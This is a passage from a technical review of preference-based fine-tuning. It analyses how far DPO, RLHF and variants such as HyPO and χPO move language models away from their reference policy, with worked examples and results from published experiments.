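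This imbalance comes from the choice of variable. Training adjusts parameters, and a softmax turns parameters into log-probabilities. The derivatives with respect to log π⁺ and log π⁻ are −βσ(−βh) and +βσ(−βh), which are always equal in size. An appendix to the paper reaches a similar conclusion for individual tokens, finding that the gradients from the two responses have the same scale. DPO's gradients with respect to its implicit rewards are also balanced, just as a reward model's are with respect to its two rewards, so this balance does not distinguish the methods, although Yan and colleagues argue that it is why reward models avoid the problem.

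The derivatives cannot establish that probability disperses to unseen responses either. If each response's score can change independently, π⁻ and the unseen responses' share of probability both go to zero. Yan and colleagues fill this gap with a verbal argument that preferred and rejected responses share tokens and patterns, so lowering the probability of one also lowers that of the other.

Their toy model, a three-layer network with four prompts and ten responses, has such sharing. Four responses serve as preferred, four serve as rejected, and two never appear in the data. The first eight each start with a probability of 0.12, and the two unseen ones each start with 0.02. During DPO, the preferred responses first became more likely and later declined, the rejected ones fell below 10^-30, and the unseen ones gained probability. Free scores could not have produced that gain, because the compared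 responses began with equal probabilities. The toy model therefore supports the claim that sharing moves probability to unseen responses. Yan and colleagues say the model amplifies the effect because it trains on the same few examples many times, while developers typically make one pass through preference data.

They then trained Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters on 5,826 pairs of solutions to maths problems. The solutions came from the 33-billion-parameter model itself, from the dataset's own answers or from a smaller Qwen model. GPT-4 marked the trained models' answers. The changes in log-probability are for the larger model:

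| Preferred from | Rejected from | Preferred, change per token | Rejected, change per token | Full marks, 33B | Full marks, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | | | 44.5% | 32.2% |
| Baichuan2 | Baichuan2 | −0.003 | −0.004 | 47.5% | 37.1% |
| Dataset | Baichuan2 | +0.158 | −0.073 | 44.2% | 32.9% |
| Baichuan2 | Qwen | +0.002 | −0.313 | 44.5% | 28.3% |
| Dataset | Qwen | +0.057 | −0.078 | 46.6% | 26.8% |

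Training on the model's own responses gave the best scores, as Yan and colleagues predicted, but the log-probabilities fit their theory less well. The preferred responses became less likely in that run and more likely in the other three, so their probability can evidently fall while the model's answers improve. The changes went in the same directions for the smaller model, whose preferred responses lost 0.05 in log-probability per token when it trained on its own responses. That loss makes a 300-token solution about three million times less likely.

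The measurements also cover only the compared responses, so they do not show whether the probability those responses lost went to good solutions, bad ones or slight rewordings of the same responses. Because the four datasets differ in quality as well as source, the scores do not isolate the effect of sampling from the model.

### When moving beyond the dataset is the aim

Song and colleagues argue that probability should move to unseen responses if the best response is among them. DPO often improves a model even though both responses in each pair lose probability, so the improvement must come from responses outside the dataset. Song and colleagues show that moving probability to unseen responses can improve the model when the reward and the policy's scores are linear functions of the same known features.

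The paper's example has a uniform reference policy and three responses, y1, y2 and y3, with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The dataset compares only y1 and y2. The printed reward weights of (10, 1) give rewards of 10, 5.5 and 1. This makes y3 the worst response, so DPO would raise the probability of y1, not y3. Swapping the weights to (1, 10) fixes the example. The rewards become 1, 5.5 and 10, and judges prefer y2 to y1 about 99% of the time.

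The features lie on a line with y2 halfway between y1 and y3, so the measured gap of 4.5 between y1 and y2 implies another 4.5 between y2 and y3. At β = 1 and with unlimited labels, DPO gives y1, y2 and y3 probabilities of 0.0001, 0.011 and 0.989. The preferred response, y2, drops from 0.33 to 0.011, and nearly all the probability goes to y3, which was never compared and happens to be the best response.

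If y3's true reward were −10, the reward would not be linear in these features, but the comparisons between y1 and y2 would stay the same. The DPO policy would therefore still produce y3 98.9% of the time, as would RLHF with a linear reward model. Extrapolation helps only if the features it relies on also track quality, and the loss cannot be used to check whether they do.

Song and colleagues tested the favourable case, in which the reward is linear in the responses' features. They used 100 responses with 16 features each and drew 10,000 comparisons from 50 of the responses, whose features varied enough to determine all 16 reward weights. They placed the best response among the other 50. Under both DPO and RLHF, the average log-probability of preferred responses fell, while the log-probability of the best response rose. The experiment confirms that extrapolation to responses outside the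 comparisons works when the reward is linear.

Language models show some sign of a similar benefit. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits the DPO update into learning from preferred responses and learning from rejected ones. Learning from rejected responses had no clear effect in steering the model towards targets within the training distribution, but later in training it helped shape behaviour outside that distribution. The paper cautiously suggests that this may partly explain why DPO generalises to new data better than supervised fine-tuning.

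### An experiment without shared features

Song and colleagues ran DPO on 500 responses that they treated as unrelated, to show what happens when there is no basis for extrapolation. They drew the rewards at random between −10 and 10 and took 10,000 comparisons from the first 250 responses. Over 5,000 iterations, the average probability of the other 250 rose from about 0.002, the value for a uniform policy, towards 0.004, the value if those 250 had all the probability. They call this potentially undesirable because those responses could have arbitrarily bad rewards.

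A softmax with one free score per response and a uniform start cannot behave this way under plain gradient descent. The average score of the compared responses stays constant, and the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. The sum of their exponentiated scores therefore never falls below its starting value, and the unseen responses' share of the probability never rises above one half. Random starting scores would not explain the result either, because with a standard normal spread, the average probability of an unseen response could reach only about 0.0025.

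Song and colleagues do not state how they parametrised the policy in this experiment. They may have used the formula printed for their 100-response experiment, which divides each weighted sum of features by the total and omits the exponential. With one positive weight per response, that formula would make the unseen share rise. The gradient for each weight is inversely proportional to the weight, so a losing response's weight falls faster than a winning one's rises. With small steps, the sum of the squared weights of the compared responses stays constant. Two weights that start at 1 would end near 1.41 and 0, reducing their total from 2 to 1.41. With 250 compared responses, the unseen share could rise from 50% to as much as 94%.

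Whatever the explanation, the published curve reflects a particular parametrisation. It is not evidence that DPO moves probability to unrelated responses when each response has its own score.

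## How far trained models have been measured to move

The first direct comparison favoured DPO. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews and then trained it to continue reviews positively. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward and the preference labels, so they could measure both parts of the shared objective, the average reward and the reverse KL divergence from π_ref. They ran DPO with β between 0.05 and 5 and PPO with target divergences between 3 and 12 nats, and evaluated each policy every 100 training steps. At any given divergence, DPO earned more reward than PPO, including a version of PPO that received the classifier's own scores instead of a learned reward.

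The closed-form solution is the optimum for PPO with the true reward, and no policy at the same divergence can earn a higher reward. The last result therefore means that PPO optimised its objective poorly in these runs. The set-up also suited DPO, because the compared responses came from the reference policy, so μ equalled π_ref. The classifier's labels were deterministic, so β could not limit how far DPO would eventually move, and the low-divergence policies in the comparison were ones that training had not yet moved far from π_ref.

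Rafailov and colleagues also trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to summarise forum posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, the figures were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. DPO therefore coped with unfamiliar prompts, but these win rates do not measure how far either policy had moved from the reference policy.

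### Responses outside the preference data

Xu and colleagues ran a simulation with eight prompts and eight possible responses to each, one of which was the best. They used small neural networks for the policy and the reward model, and the preference dataset covered only some of the prompt-response pairs. DPO raised the probability of an uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO kept the uncovered responses rare, although its reward model had overrated some of them.

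The response whose probability rose was already in the support of π_ref, and its density ratio of 2.1 is far smaller than the exact RLHF optimum allows. Its starting probability of 0.11 is close to one in eight, so π_ref may have been nearly uniform. If it was, plain gradient descent with a separate score for each response could not have doubled the probability, and the gain must have come from the network's shared parameters.

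The next experiment used SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 comparisons with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. The safer response counted as preferred unless both were safe, in which case the more helpful one did. All runs started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset.

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
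| Fine-tuning on Alpaca only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after extra fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Four rounds of DPO on the model's own responses | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's poor first result to the gap between the model's responses and those in the dataset. Extra fine-tuning narrows this gap by moving π_ref towards the data. Iterative DPO narrows it by training on new responses that the model generates in each round and a learned reward model labels. Safety improved with both methods, but neither test isolates the effect of the gap, because fine-tuning on safe responses also teaches safety directly and iterative DPO adds a reward model. Iterative DPO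 also resets the reference policy after each round, so its high safety rate doesn't show that the policy stayed near the original model.

DPO did worst on code. Xu and colleagues built preference pairs from the correct and incorrect programs in CodeContests, a set of competition problems. They trained the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama, had it write 1,000 programs per problem, and submitted ten that passed the public tests. The fine-tuned model solved 15.2% of the test problems. PPO raised this to 22.4%, while DPO lowered it to zero and iterative DPO to 3.2%. After one epoch, the DPO model produced many meaningless snippets of code.

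This is the most striking sign in these experiments that a policy left the practical support of π_ref, since a model that solves 15% of competition problems presumably seldom writes meaningless code. However, a pass rate of zero does not show how seldom. PPO's success is not evidence for staying close to π_ref either, because its best runs used a reference policy that slowly followed the policy in training. Xu and colleagues feared that a fixed reference would hold the model back on hard tasks. On APPS, another set of programming problems, using the moving reference raised the share of competition-level problems solved from 7.5% to 9.1%. PPO with a small batch size and no normalisation of its training signal also did badly on APPS, cutting the score on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Poor optimisation can therefore cause a collapse in performance even with a KL penalty.

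### Quality as the divergence grows

As a policy moves away from π_ref, its quality usually rises and then falls. Researchers first documented this pattern, called overoptimisation, in RLHF. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises Gao and colleagues' 2023 finding that the true reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then declines past a certain point. It adds that this point must depend on how many comparisons the reward model learned from.

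Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 work on scaling laws found the same rise and fall in quality without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries. They tested DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β each; SLiC's loss stops widening the gap once it reaches a fixed margin. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones on 256 prompts. Policies with a low β often peaked after a quarter of an epoch, then got worse as their divergence kept rising. The smallest model diverged most and declined soonest. IPO reached lower divergences than DPO at the same setting, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline.

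The win rates roughly followed the formula from RLHF,

R(d) = d(a − b log d), with d = √KL(π‖π_ref),

where a and b are constants to fit. The curve peaks where the divergence equals e^(2a/b − 2). This formula halved the error of a quadratic curve in the divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data do not single it out. The study included no PPO runs, and the resemblance to RLHF is one of shape. It cannot show which method declines sooner.

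For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted the win rate, so developers could not have spotted the decline from these usual training statistics. Correcting for length, which DPO is known to exploit, changed the curves but did not remove the hump. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes humped curves as common among DPO and its variants.

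Rafailov and colleagues tracked where training moves probability in a small decision tree, in which a policy makes three choices among three actions, giving 27 possible paths. They fine-tuned a recurrent network on three of the paths, then trained it with DPO, IPO or SLiC on a single comparison between two of those three. All three methods moved substantial probability to the other 25 paths, and often concentrated it on a few of them. DPO's results were noisy and differed between runs. The 25 paths include the third path from fine-tuning, which the reference policy would often take, so their total overstates how much probability moved to paths that the reference policy rarely takes.

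Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, varied β in a set-up closer to current practice, where the preference data consist of other models' responses. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. Quality is the length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following. The ranking columns show the share of held-out pairs in which the policy assigns the preferred response the higher probability.

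| β | Mistral, quality | Mistral, ranking | Tulu 2, quality | Tulu 2, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate output | 68.0% |

As β fell, both models first improved and then got worse, but they kept getting better at ranking the preference pairs. At β = 0.005, Tulu 2 ranked the pairs best but could no longer write usable answers. The failure therefore came from responses that the pairs did not constrain. The best β was five to ten times lower than the 0.1 that the developers of Zephyr and Tulu 2 had chosen, so some movement away from π_ref helped.

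Most token probabilities changed little, but the probability of the token that ends a response fell by a factor of more than 10,000 on average. A drop this large can change the model little in the middle of a sentence, where that token is already very unlikely. If its probability there falls from 10^-6 to 10^-10, the reverse KL divergence at that position is about 10^-6 nats. The same proportional drop at the natural end of an answer would make the model keep writing after the answer is complete.

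### Online and offline training at equal divergence

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared offline training, on a fixed dataset, with online training, on the model's own responses. Both arms trained 770-million-parameter policies with the IPO loss, so the comparison isolates the effect of sampling better than one between DPO and PPO would. An 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced human judges and relabelled four public datasets. The offline arm learned directly from these labels, while the online arm learned from a smaller preference model fitted to them.

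Quality rose and then fell as the online and offline policies diverged further from the reference policy. At equal divergence, the online policies generally did better. Their best results were also higher on all four datasets, with the largest differences on summarisation and helpfulness. The offline policies had the advantage in tuning, because Tang and colleagues pooled offline runs over several learning rates, penalty weights and training lengths but used only one configuration for the online policies.

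They then tested whether the online arm won because it saw more kinds of response. They saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and used them as a fixed dataset, so that offline training had the same responses and labels. This hardly closed the gap on three of the four datasets, but it closed most of it on the fourth, which came from Chatbot Arena. Shuffling did harm only when it was heavy. Missing responses therefore don't fully explain the gap. It also matters that each pair arrives while the policy is still likely to produce it.

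Offline training also improved only slightly on the starting model when Tang and colleagues drew both responses in each pair from strong, fully trained online policies. Data close to the starting policy worked better. This fits the SafeRLHF results, where DPO gained from comparisons of the model's own responses. One explanation, from *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), is that offline methods regularise the policy only on responses in the data, so the policy moves away from the reference without producing better responses.

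Swamy and colleagues, who doubt that regularisation explains most of the gap between offline and online training, measured that gap using the DPO loss for both. GPT-4o compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. Offline DPO won 49.7% of comparisons and online DPO won 56.1% with the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and 54.9% and 60.8% with the 2.8-billion-parameter model. A second epoch of offline training raised the smaller model's win rate only to 52.2%, whereas a round of online training after offline DPO raised it to 59.3%. That online round used the offline DPO policy as its reference, so the improvement did not depend on a penalty for leaving the original model.

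Their explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model can learn a simple rule for judging from limited data, and reinforcement learning then considers only policies that are optimal for simple rules, whereas DPO must choose among all policies. In support, they report that a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters was nearly as good as one with 6.9 billion at picking the best of up to 25 summaries from a policy with 6.9 billion parameters.

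They tested the explanation on two tasks where judging should be no easier than writing. With two-word summaries, online training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. But there are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than longer ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better, which would also explain the small gain.

The other task scored summaries by their word overlap with a human-written reference that the models were not given. Online training left the score almost unchanged, at 0.352 against 0.354. Coverage cannot easily explain this, because the compared responses again came from the policy, and online training had raised the win rate from 56.8% to 65.2% in a similar set-up with GPT-4o as judge. A simpler explanation is that the reward model could not learn to predict the overlap without the reference, and so gave the policy little useful signal.

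### Forgetting as a sign of drift

Since 2025, much of the research on how far training moves a model has focused on what the model forgets. Most of these studies compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, and only a few include DPO.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. For reinforcement learning, they used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each sampled response against others to the same prompt. They rewarded only correct answers and used no KL penalty. Across dozens of settings, models trained with GRPO learned the new tasks with almost no loss on six older benchmarks, while models trained with supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks but lost much more on the older benchmarks.

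Forgetting closely followed KL(π_ref‖π), measured on the new task. A curve predicting forgetting from this divergence explained 96% of the variance in a small experiment with images of digits, and 71% in the language models. In the digit experiment, fine-tuning on the correct labels nearest to the original model's predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the distribution the model learned mattered more than the algorithm.

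Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning favours solutions near the starting model even without a KL penalty. If π_ref succeeds with probability c, the closest policy that always succeeds, measured by reverse KL divergence, is π_ref restricted to its correct answers. That policy stays within π_ref's support, and its divergence from π_ref is −log c, or 2.3 nats for a success rate of 10%.

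One study compared four kinds of training, which differed in whether the model sampled its own responses and whether it learned from bad ones. Models trained on their own responses moved less and forgot less, whether or not they also learned from bad ones. DPO learns from a fixed dataset that includes bad examples, so this result groups it with the kinds of training that moved the model further.

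Later studies complicate the picture:

- *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less divergence and less forgetting with GRPO than with fine-tuning. But the correlation between the two measures was only 0.52, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting.
- *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) measured drift by comparing samples of model output. Two runs had almost identical drift, 0.01093 and 0.01092, but one retained 83% of the model's earlier performance and the other 95%. A small reinforcement learning run drifted just as far and forgot almost nothing.
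- *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) studies a method in which the model samples its own responses but imitates a copy of itself that has extra information. It proves that this target lies at least as far from the original model as the reward requires, and usually further. Sampling from the policy decides where the model gets feedback. It doesn't ensure that the feedback keeps the model close.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) challenges *RL's Razor* most directly. It trained models to imitate a teacher and found that using the student's own responses did not consistently improve accuracy or reduce forgetting. The learning rate mattered more, and with one of the two losses, lowering it removed most of the forgetting and reduced accuracy only slightly. The result may not carry over to DPO and RLHF, because a teacher supplies a complete target for every token, which neither preference labels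 nor a reward can do. But it raises the possibility that some reported differences between methods are partly due to different learning rates.

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven open models, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal and medical data. DPO on 126,000 preference pairs changed the models' general abilities and habits less than fine-tuning on 60,000 examples did, and it partly restored abilities that fine-tuning had damaged. Offline preference training on a current model therefore need not cause a collapse like the one on CodeContests. The study did not test reinforcement learning, so it compares DPO only with fine-tuning.

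*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares DPO directly with GRPO by how often the model keeps to a required format on unfamiliar prompts. DPO failed at low values of β. The paper blames its narrow focus on the two responses in each pair, which leaves all others unsupervised. But GRPO lost a point of reward for every format error during training, so it practised the very thing the test measured. (The tested values of β include zero, where the standard DPO loss is constant and trains nothing.)

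### Limits of KL as a measurement

Two policies can have the same KL divergence from π_ref even if one stays within π_ref's practical support and the other sometimes leaves it. If a policy writes only the best 1/148 of what π_ref writes, every density ratio is 148 and the divergence is about 5 nats. π_ref produces responses like these about once in 148 attempts. If another policy copies π_ref 99% of the time and otherwise writes gibberish with a log density ratio of 500, its divergence is also about 5 nats. Comparing DPO with RLHF at equal divergence therefore does not show which stays better within the practical support.

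Estimates of divergence based on samples can miss such gibberish, just as PPO's penalty can. If gibberish made up 0.1% of responses, it would add about 0.5 nats to the true divergence, but 77% of samples of 256 responses would contain none of it and give an estimate near zero. A sample with one such response would give about 2 nats. Tang and colleagues estimated their divergences from one response to each of 256 prompts, which is enough to plot broad trends but not to find rare failures.

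In the sentiment experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used a more informative estimate, adding up the divergence between the policy's and the reference model's next-token distributions at each step of a sampled response. This covers every possible next token, so it can register a dangerous token before the policy picks it, but it cannot measure what the policy would write after that token.

*RL's Razor* measures KL(π_ref‖π), which averages over responses from the original model. It rises when the trained model stops giving some of those responses, but new responses barely affect it. If a policy moved half its probability to responses that π_ref never produces and halved the probability of everything else, KL(π_ref‖π) would be log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the reverse divergence, KL(π‖π_ref), would be infinite. A model can therefore forget little and still move far outside the reference policy's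 support.

A divergence also describes only the prompts used to measure it. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the reward lost on an earlier task is at most

B √(HK/2),

where B is the bound on the reward, H the maximum length in tokens and K the average divergence per token on that earlier task. Staying close on the current task gives this protection only if the two tasks have similar prompts. Even with the right prompts, the bound is loose. For 500 tokens and a divergence of 0.001 nats per token, it allows a loss of half of B.

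No number of samples can prove that a policy stays strictly within the reference policy's support. If 256 sampled responses all lay inside it, up to 1.2% of the policy's output could still lie outside at the 95% confidence level, and 10,000 responses would only lower that limit to 0.03%. Researchers can compute the exact probability under π_ref of anything the trained model writes, but a tiny value does not show that a response is outside the support, because ordinary long answers are also extremely unlikely. They can settle the question only from how the model is built, for instance if the same mask on forbidden tokens applies to both policies.

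## Changes to DPO that hold the policy nearer the reference

The proposed remedies for DPO's drift change what the loss penalises, the reward gaps it aims for, or the responses it compares.

### A KL penalty on the model's own samples

Song and colleagues restore the missing reverse KL penalty in a method they call hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). Their starting point is the constraint KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ 2R'/β, which would give DPO the same guarantee as RLHF. Developers cannot search through every policy that satisfies it, and they don't know R', so HyPO replaces the constraint with a penalty whose weight λ they can tune:

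L_DPO(π) + λ KL(π‖π_ref).

Each training step computes the DPO loss on a batch of labelled pairs. The current policy then writes new responses to prompts from the dataset, which supply an estimate of the penalty's gradient:

E_{y∼π}[ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) ∇ log π(y|x) ].

A sampled response that has become much likelier than under π_ref therefore gets a strong push downwards. Nobody needs to label or score it.

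The exact HyPO loss prevents the policy from giving any probability to a response that has zero probability under π_ref, because the KL penalty would be infinite. The penalty also has a large effect on responses that are very rare under π_ref. When y3 has a reference probability of 10^-9, the policy (0.146, 0.054, 0.8) has almost the minimum DPO loss, but its KL divergence from π_ref is 16 nats, so even λ = 0.001 adds 0.016 to its loss. However, HyPO estimates the penalty from samples, so it can miss rare departures from π_ref, as PPO can.

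The penalty does not stop a policy from dropping responses. In the original example from Xu and colleagues, where y1 wins every comparison, the optimum at β = 0.1 still puts all the probability on y1, (1, 0, 0), for any λ below about 0.99.

Song and colleagues tested HyPO on forum-post summaries of at most 53 tokens, with GPT-4 as the judge and three runs per method:

| Pythia model | Method | Win rate | KL from π_ref, in nats |
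|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The drop in divergence is large compared with the variation between runs. The gain in quality is less certain for the smaller model, where win rates varied by about 2.5 points from run to run. *Understanding Preference Fine-Tuning Through the Lens of Coverage* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, reported HyPO divergences of 25.2 and 45.1 nats and gains of about four points at both sizes. There, the larger HyPO model scored lower than DPO on the learned reward, but it scored higher in the published version.

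At a divergence of 49 nats, the policy's summaries are typically still e^49, or about 2 × 10^21, times likelier under the policy than under π_ref. HyPO reduced the drift in these runs but did not keep the policy near the practical support of the reference.

Song and colleagues also trained the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the score fell from 8.10 to 7.75 with DPO, while with HyPO it was 8.09.

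HyPO's main drawback is that it has to generate text during training. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* estimates that sampling is typically 10 to 100 times slower than training. HyPO avoids PPO's reward model and value network, but its win rates on summaries are below those published for PPO in a similar set-up. Song and colleagues suggest that a learned reward may generalise better, an advantage that a KL penalty alone would not provide.

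### Finite targets from a reward model

The distillation method that Fisch and colleagues tested on length-biased summaries gives each pair a finite target. A reward model r̂ scores two responses, and the policy minimises

E[ ( r̂(x,y) − r̂(x,y') − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log(π(y'|x)/π_ref(y'|x)) )² ].

If the reward model scores one response 2 points higher than the other, the target log-ratio gap at β = 0.1 is 20, and the loss rises if the gap exceeds that. The policy can therefore no longer lower its loss by reducing the rejected response's probability to zero. IPO is the special case in which the preferred response has a reward of 1 and the rejected response has 0.

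Their Theorem 1 proves that the policy minimising this loss is RLHF's optimal policy for the same reward, for any β. The theorem requires π_ref to give every response a positive probability, the training pairs to cover every possible pair of responses, and the reward to be finite. The first condition rules out a policy leaving the exact support. The second fails for any finite dataset.

When either condition fails, the loss still depends only on log-ratios between compared responses. As with DPO, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged. Distillation therefore keeps compared responses from disappearing but does not limit how far the policy moves towards responses that were not compared.

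Because the pairs need no human labels, developers could narrow the gaps in coverage by adding many more pairs, including some with responses from π_ref or the current policy. They would also have to train a reward model and score each response once, but they can do the scoring in parallel before they train the policy.

### Penalising the loss of reference responses

A reward model can be wrong, so Fisch and colleagues also consider a set of plausible reward models. They look for the policy that maximizes the worst-case improvement over π_ref minus the usual KL penalty. According to their Theorem 2, this policy has the smallest forward divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), among the RLHF-optimal policies for those reward models. In practice they add γ KL(π_ref‖π) to the distillation loss. Adding it to the DPO loss instead gives what they call pessimistic DPO.

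Huang and colleagues object that this kind of argument requires a convex set of rewards, meaning that any average of two rewards in the set is also in the set. Neural networks do not generally satisfy this condition.

Unlike the DPO loss, the forward divergence changes when the policy's probabilities are rescaled. Suppose a policy puts a share q of its probability outside the support of π_ref. Moving that share back inside, in proportion to the policy's existing probabilities there, leaves the DPO loss unchanged and lowers the forward divergence by −log(1 − q). The exact optimum of pessimistic DPO therefore stays within the support for any positive γ.

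But the penalty for leaving the reference policy's support is small. If 10% of the policy's output moves outside it, the forward divergence rises by only 0.105, which adds 0.001 to the loss at γ = 0.01, the highest weight in the main experiments. The penalty is almost the same whether that 10% moves to a response with a reference probability of one in a million or to one with a probability of 10^-50, whereas the reverse divergence for the latter would be about 11 nats. Pessimistic DPO prevents departures at its exact optimum, but in ordinary training it only makes them less likely.

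Pessimistic DPO's forward-divergence penalty is better at keeping responses that π_ref already gives, since giving any of them zero probability makes the divergence infinite. In the example where y1 always beats y2, pessimistic DPO with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.01 leaves y2 with a probability of about 1.6 × 10^-13. DPO's limit is zero, but even with the penalty the response would never appear in practice. Estimating the penalty requires samples only from π_ref, so developers can generate them in advance, whereas HyPO must keep sampling from the policy as it changes.

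In their length-biased experiments, Fisch and colleagues also tried an ensemble of five reward models, each trained with a different length bias. The ensemble generally did best when longer summaries won at most half of the pairs. Pessimistic DPO showed no benefit over the distillation methods, so the finite reward targets seem to matter more here than the forward penalty. On dialogue data without added bias, the ensemble method won 49.7% of direct comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%. These results measure reward and response quality, not distance from π_ref.

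Some penalties that use the reference policy push the policy away from it. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) adds a penalty on the response that π_ref would generate by always choosing the most likely token. The penalty applies only while the policy gives the preferred response a lower likelihood than the rejected one. On AlpacaEval 2, the method improved the length-adjusted win rate by 5.3% for a Llama 3 model and 4.4% for a Gemma 2 model, relative to the baselines. Because the penalty discourages π_ref's own response, these gains are not evidence for staying close to π_ref.

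### A penalty on the density ratio

The KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the density ratio. Huang and colleagues add a penalty on the ratio itself in their method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO). Its objective is

E_π[r] − (β/2) E_π[π/π_ref] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

Writing z for the density ratio, the optimal policy satisfies r = β(z + log z) plus a constant for each prompt. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry model, as in the derivation of DPO, gives the loss

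−E[ log σ( clip( β(z_w + log z_w) − β(z_l + log z_l) ) ) ],

where the clip keeps the gap between −2R_max and 2R_max when true rewards lie between 0 and R_max. Apart from the clip, the only change to DPO is the extra z. The logarithm has to stay because a chi-squared penalty alone can give some responses in the support a probability of exactly zero, and the formula for the reward then no longer holds.

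The additional term tightly limits how much the policy can raise the probability of rare responses. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1. Some response always has a density ratio z of at most 1, so z + log z cannot exceed 1 + 2/0.1 = 21 for any response, which limits z to about 18. Under the KL penalty, the limit is 4.9 × 10^8. The response with reference probability 10^-9, which RLHF's optimum raised to 0.33, would reach only 1.8 × 10^-8.

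However, this is a property of the optimal policy, and the χPO loss alone does not enforce it. The loss depends only on differences in z + log z between compared responses. Lowering z + log z by the same amount for every compared response leaves the loss unchanged and frees probability for other responses. With π_ref = (0.5, 0.5, 0), β = 1 and a 73% preference for y1, the policies (0.624, 0.376, 0) and (0.140, 0.060, 0.8) both minimise the loss.

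Only the assumptions that Huang and colleagues make about the policy class rule out such policies. They assume that any two implicit rewards differ by at most V_max, which makes the density ratio at most of order V_max/β. χPO thus limits the policy if the policy class already obeys this bound, but its loss does not stop the policy from putting probability outside the reference's support.

### What chi-squared regularisation guarantees

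Under those assumptions, χPO needs π_ref to cover only the policy it competes with. Let π* be any such policy, and let C* be its average density ratio, E_{π*}[π*/π_ref]. With a suitable β and n comparisons, the average true reward of χPO's policy falls short of that of π* by at most a constant times

V_max e^(2R_max) √( C* log(|Π|/δ) / n ),

with probability at least 1 − δ, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class.

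For example, a policy that draws 16 responses from π_ref and keeps the best has a C* of at most 16. A policy that always gives a response with reference probability 10^-47 has a C* of 10^47, which makes the bound too loose to be useful for a comparison with that policy. The best β depends on C*, which developers do not know. Setting β proportional to 1/√n gives a guarantee for every π* at once, but the bound then depends on C* instead of √C*.

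The proof uses the density ratio to bound the reward error. If the learned reward gaps have a root mean squared error of ε on samples from π_ref, the average error on samples from another policy is at most about √C ε, where C is that policy's average density ratio. Because the chi-squared penalty grows in proportion to C and the possible error grows only with √C, the policy can gain at most about ε²/β by exploiting errors, however far it moves from π_ref. A KL penalty can grow much more slowly than C, so it does not guarantee such a limit.

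Huang and colleagues show the difference with the four-response example in which the learner mistakes a rare bad response for a good one. At β = 0.1, DPO's average true reward is 0.20. With the same mistaken reward, the optimal χPO policy gives the safe response 93% of the time and the bad one 3%, for an average of 0.47. Tuning β would raise DPO's average to only about 0.42.

They turn a two-prompt version of this example into a general lower bound. The example includes a policy that never makes a response more than twice as likely as π_ref does. With constant probability, DPO trained on n comparisons falls short of that policy by a fixed amount if β is at most 1/(2 log n), and by at least order 1/log n if β is larger. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.05 would take 400 comparisons if the error shrank as 1/√n, but about 500 million if it shrank as 1/log n.

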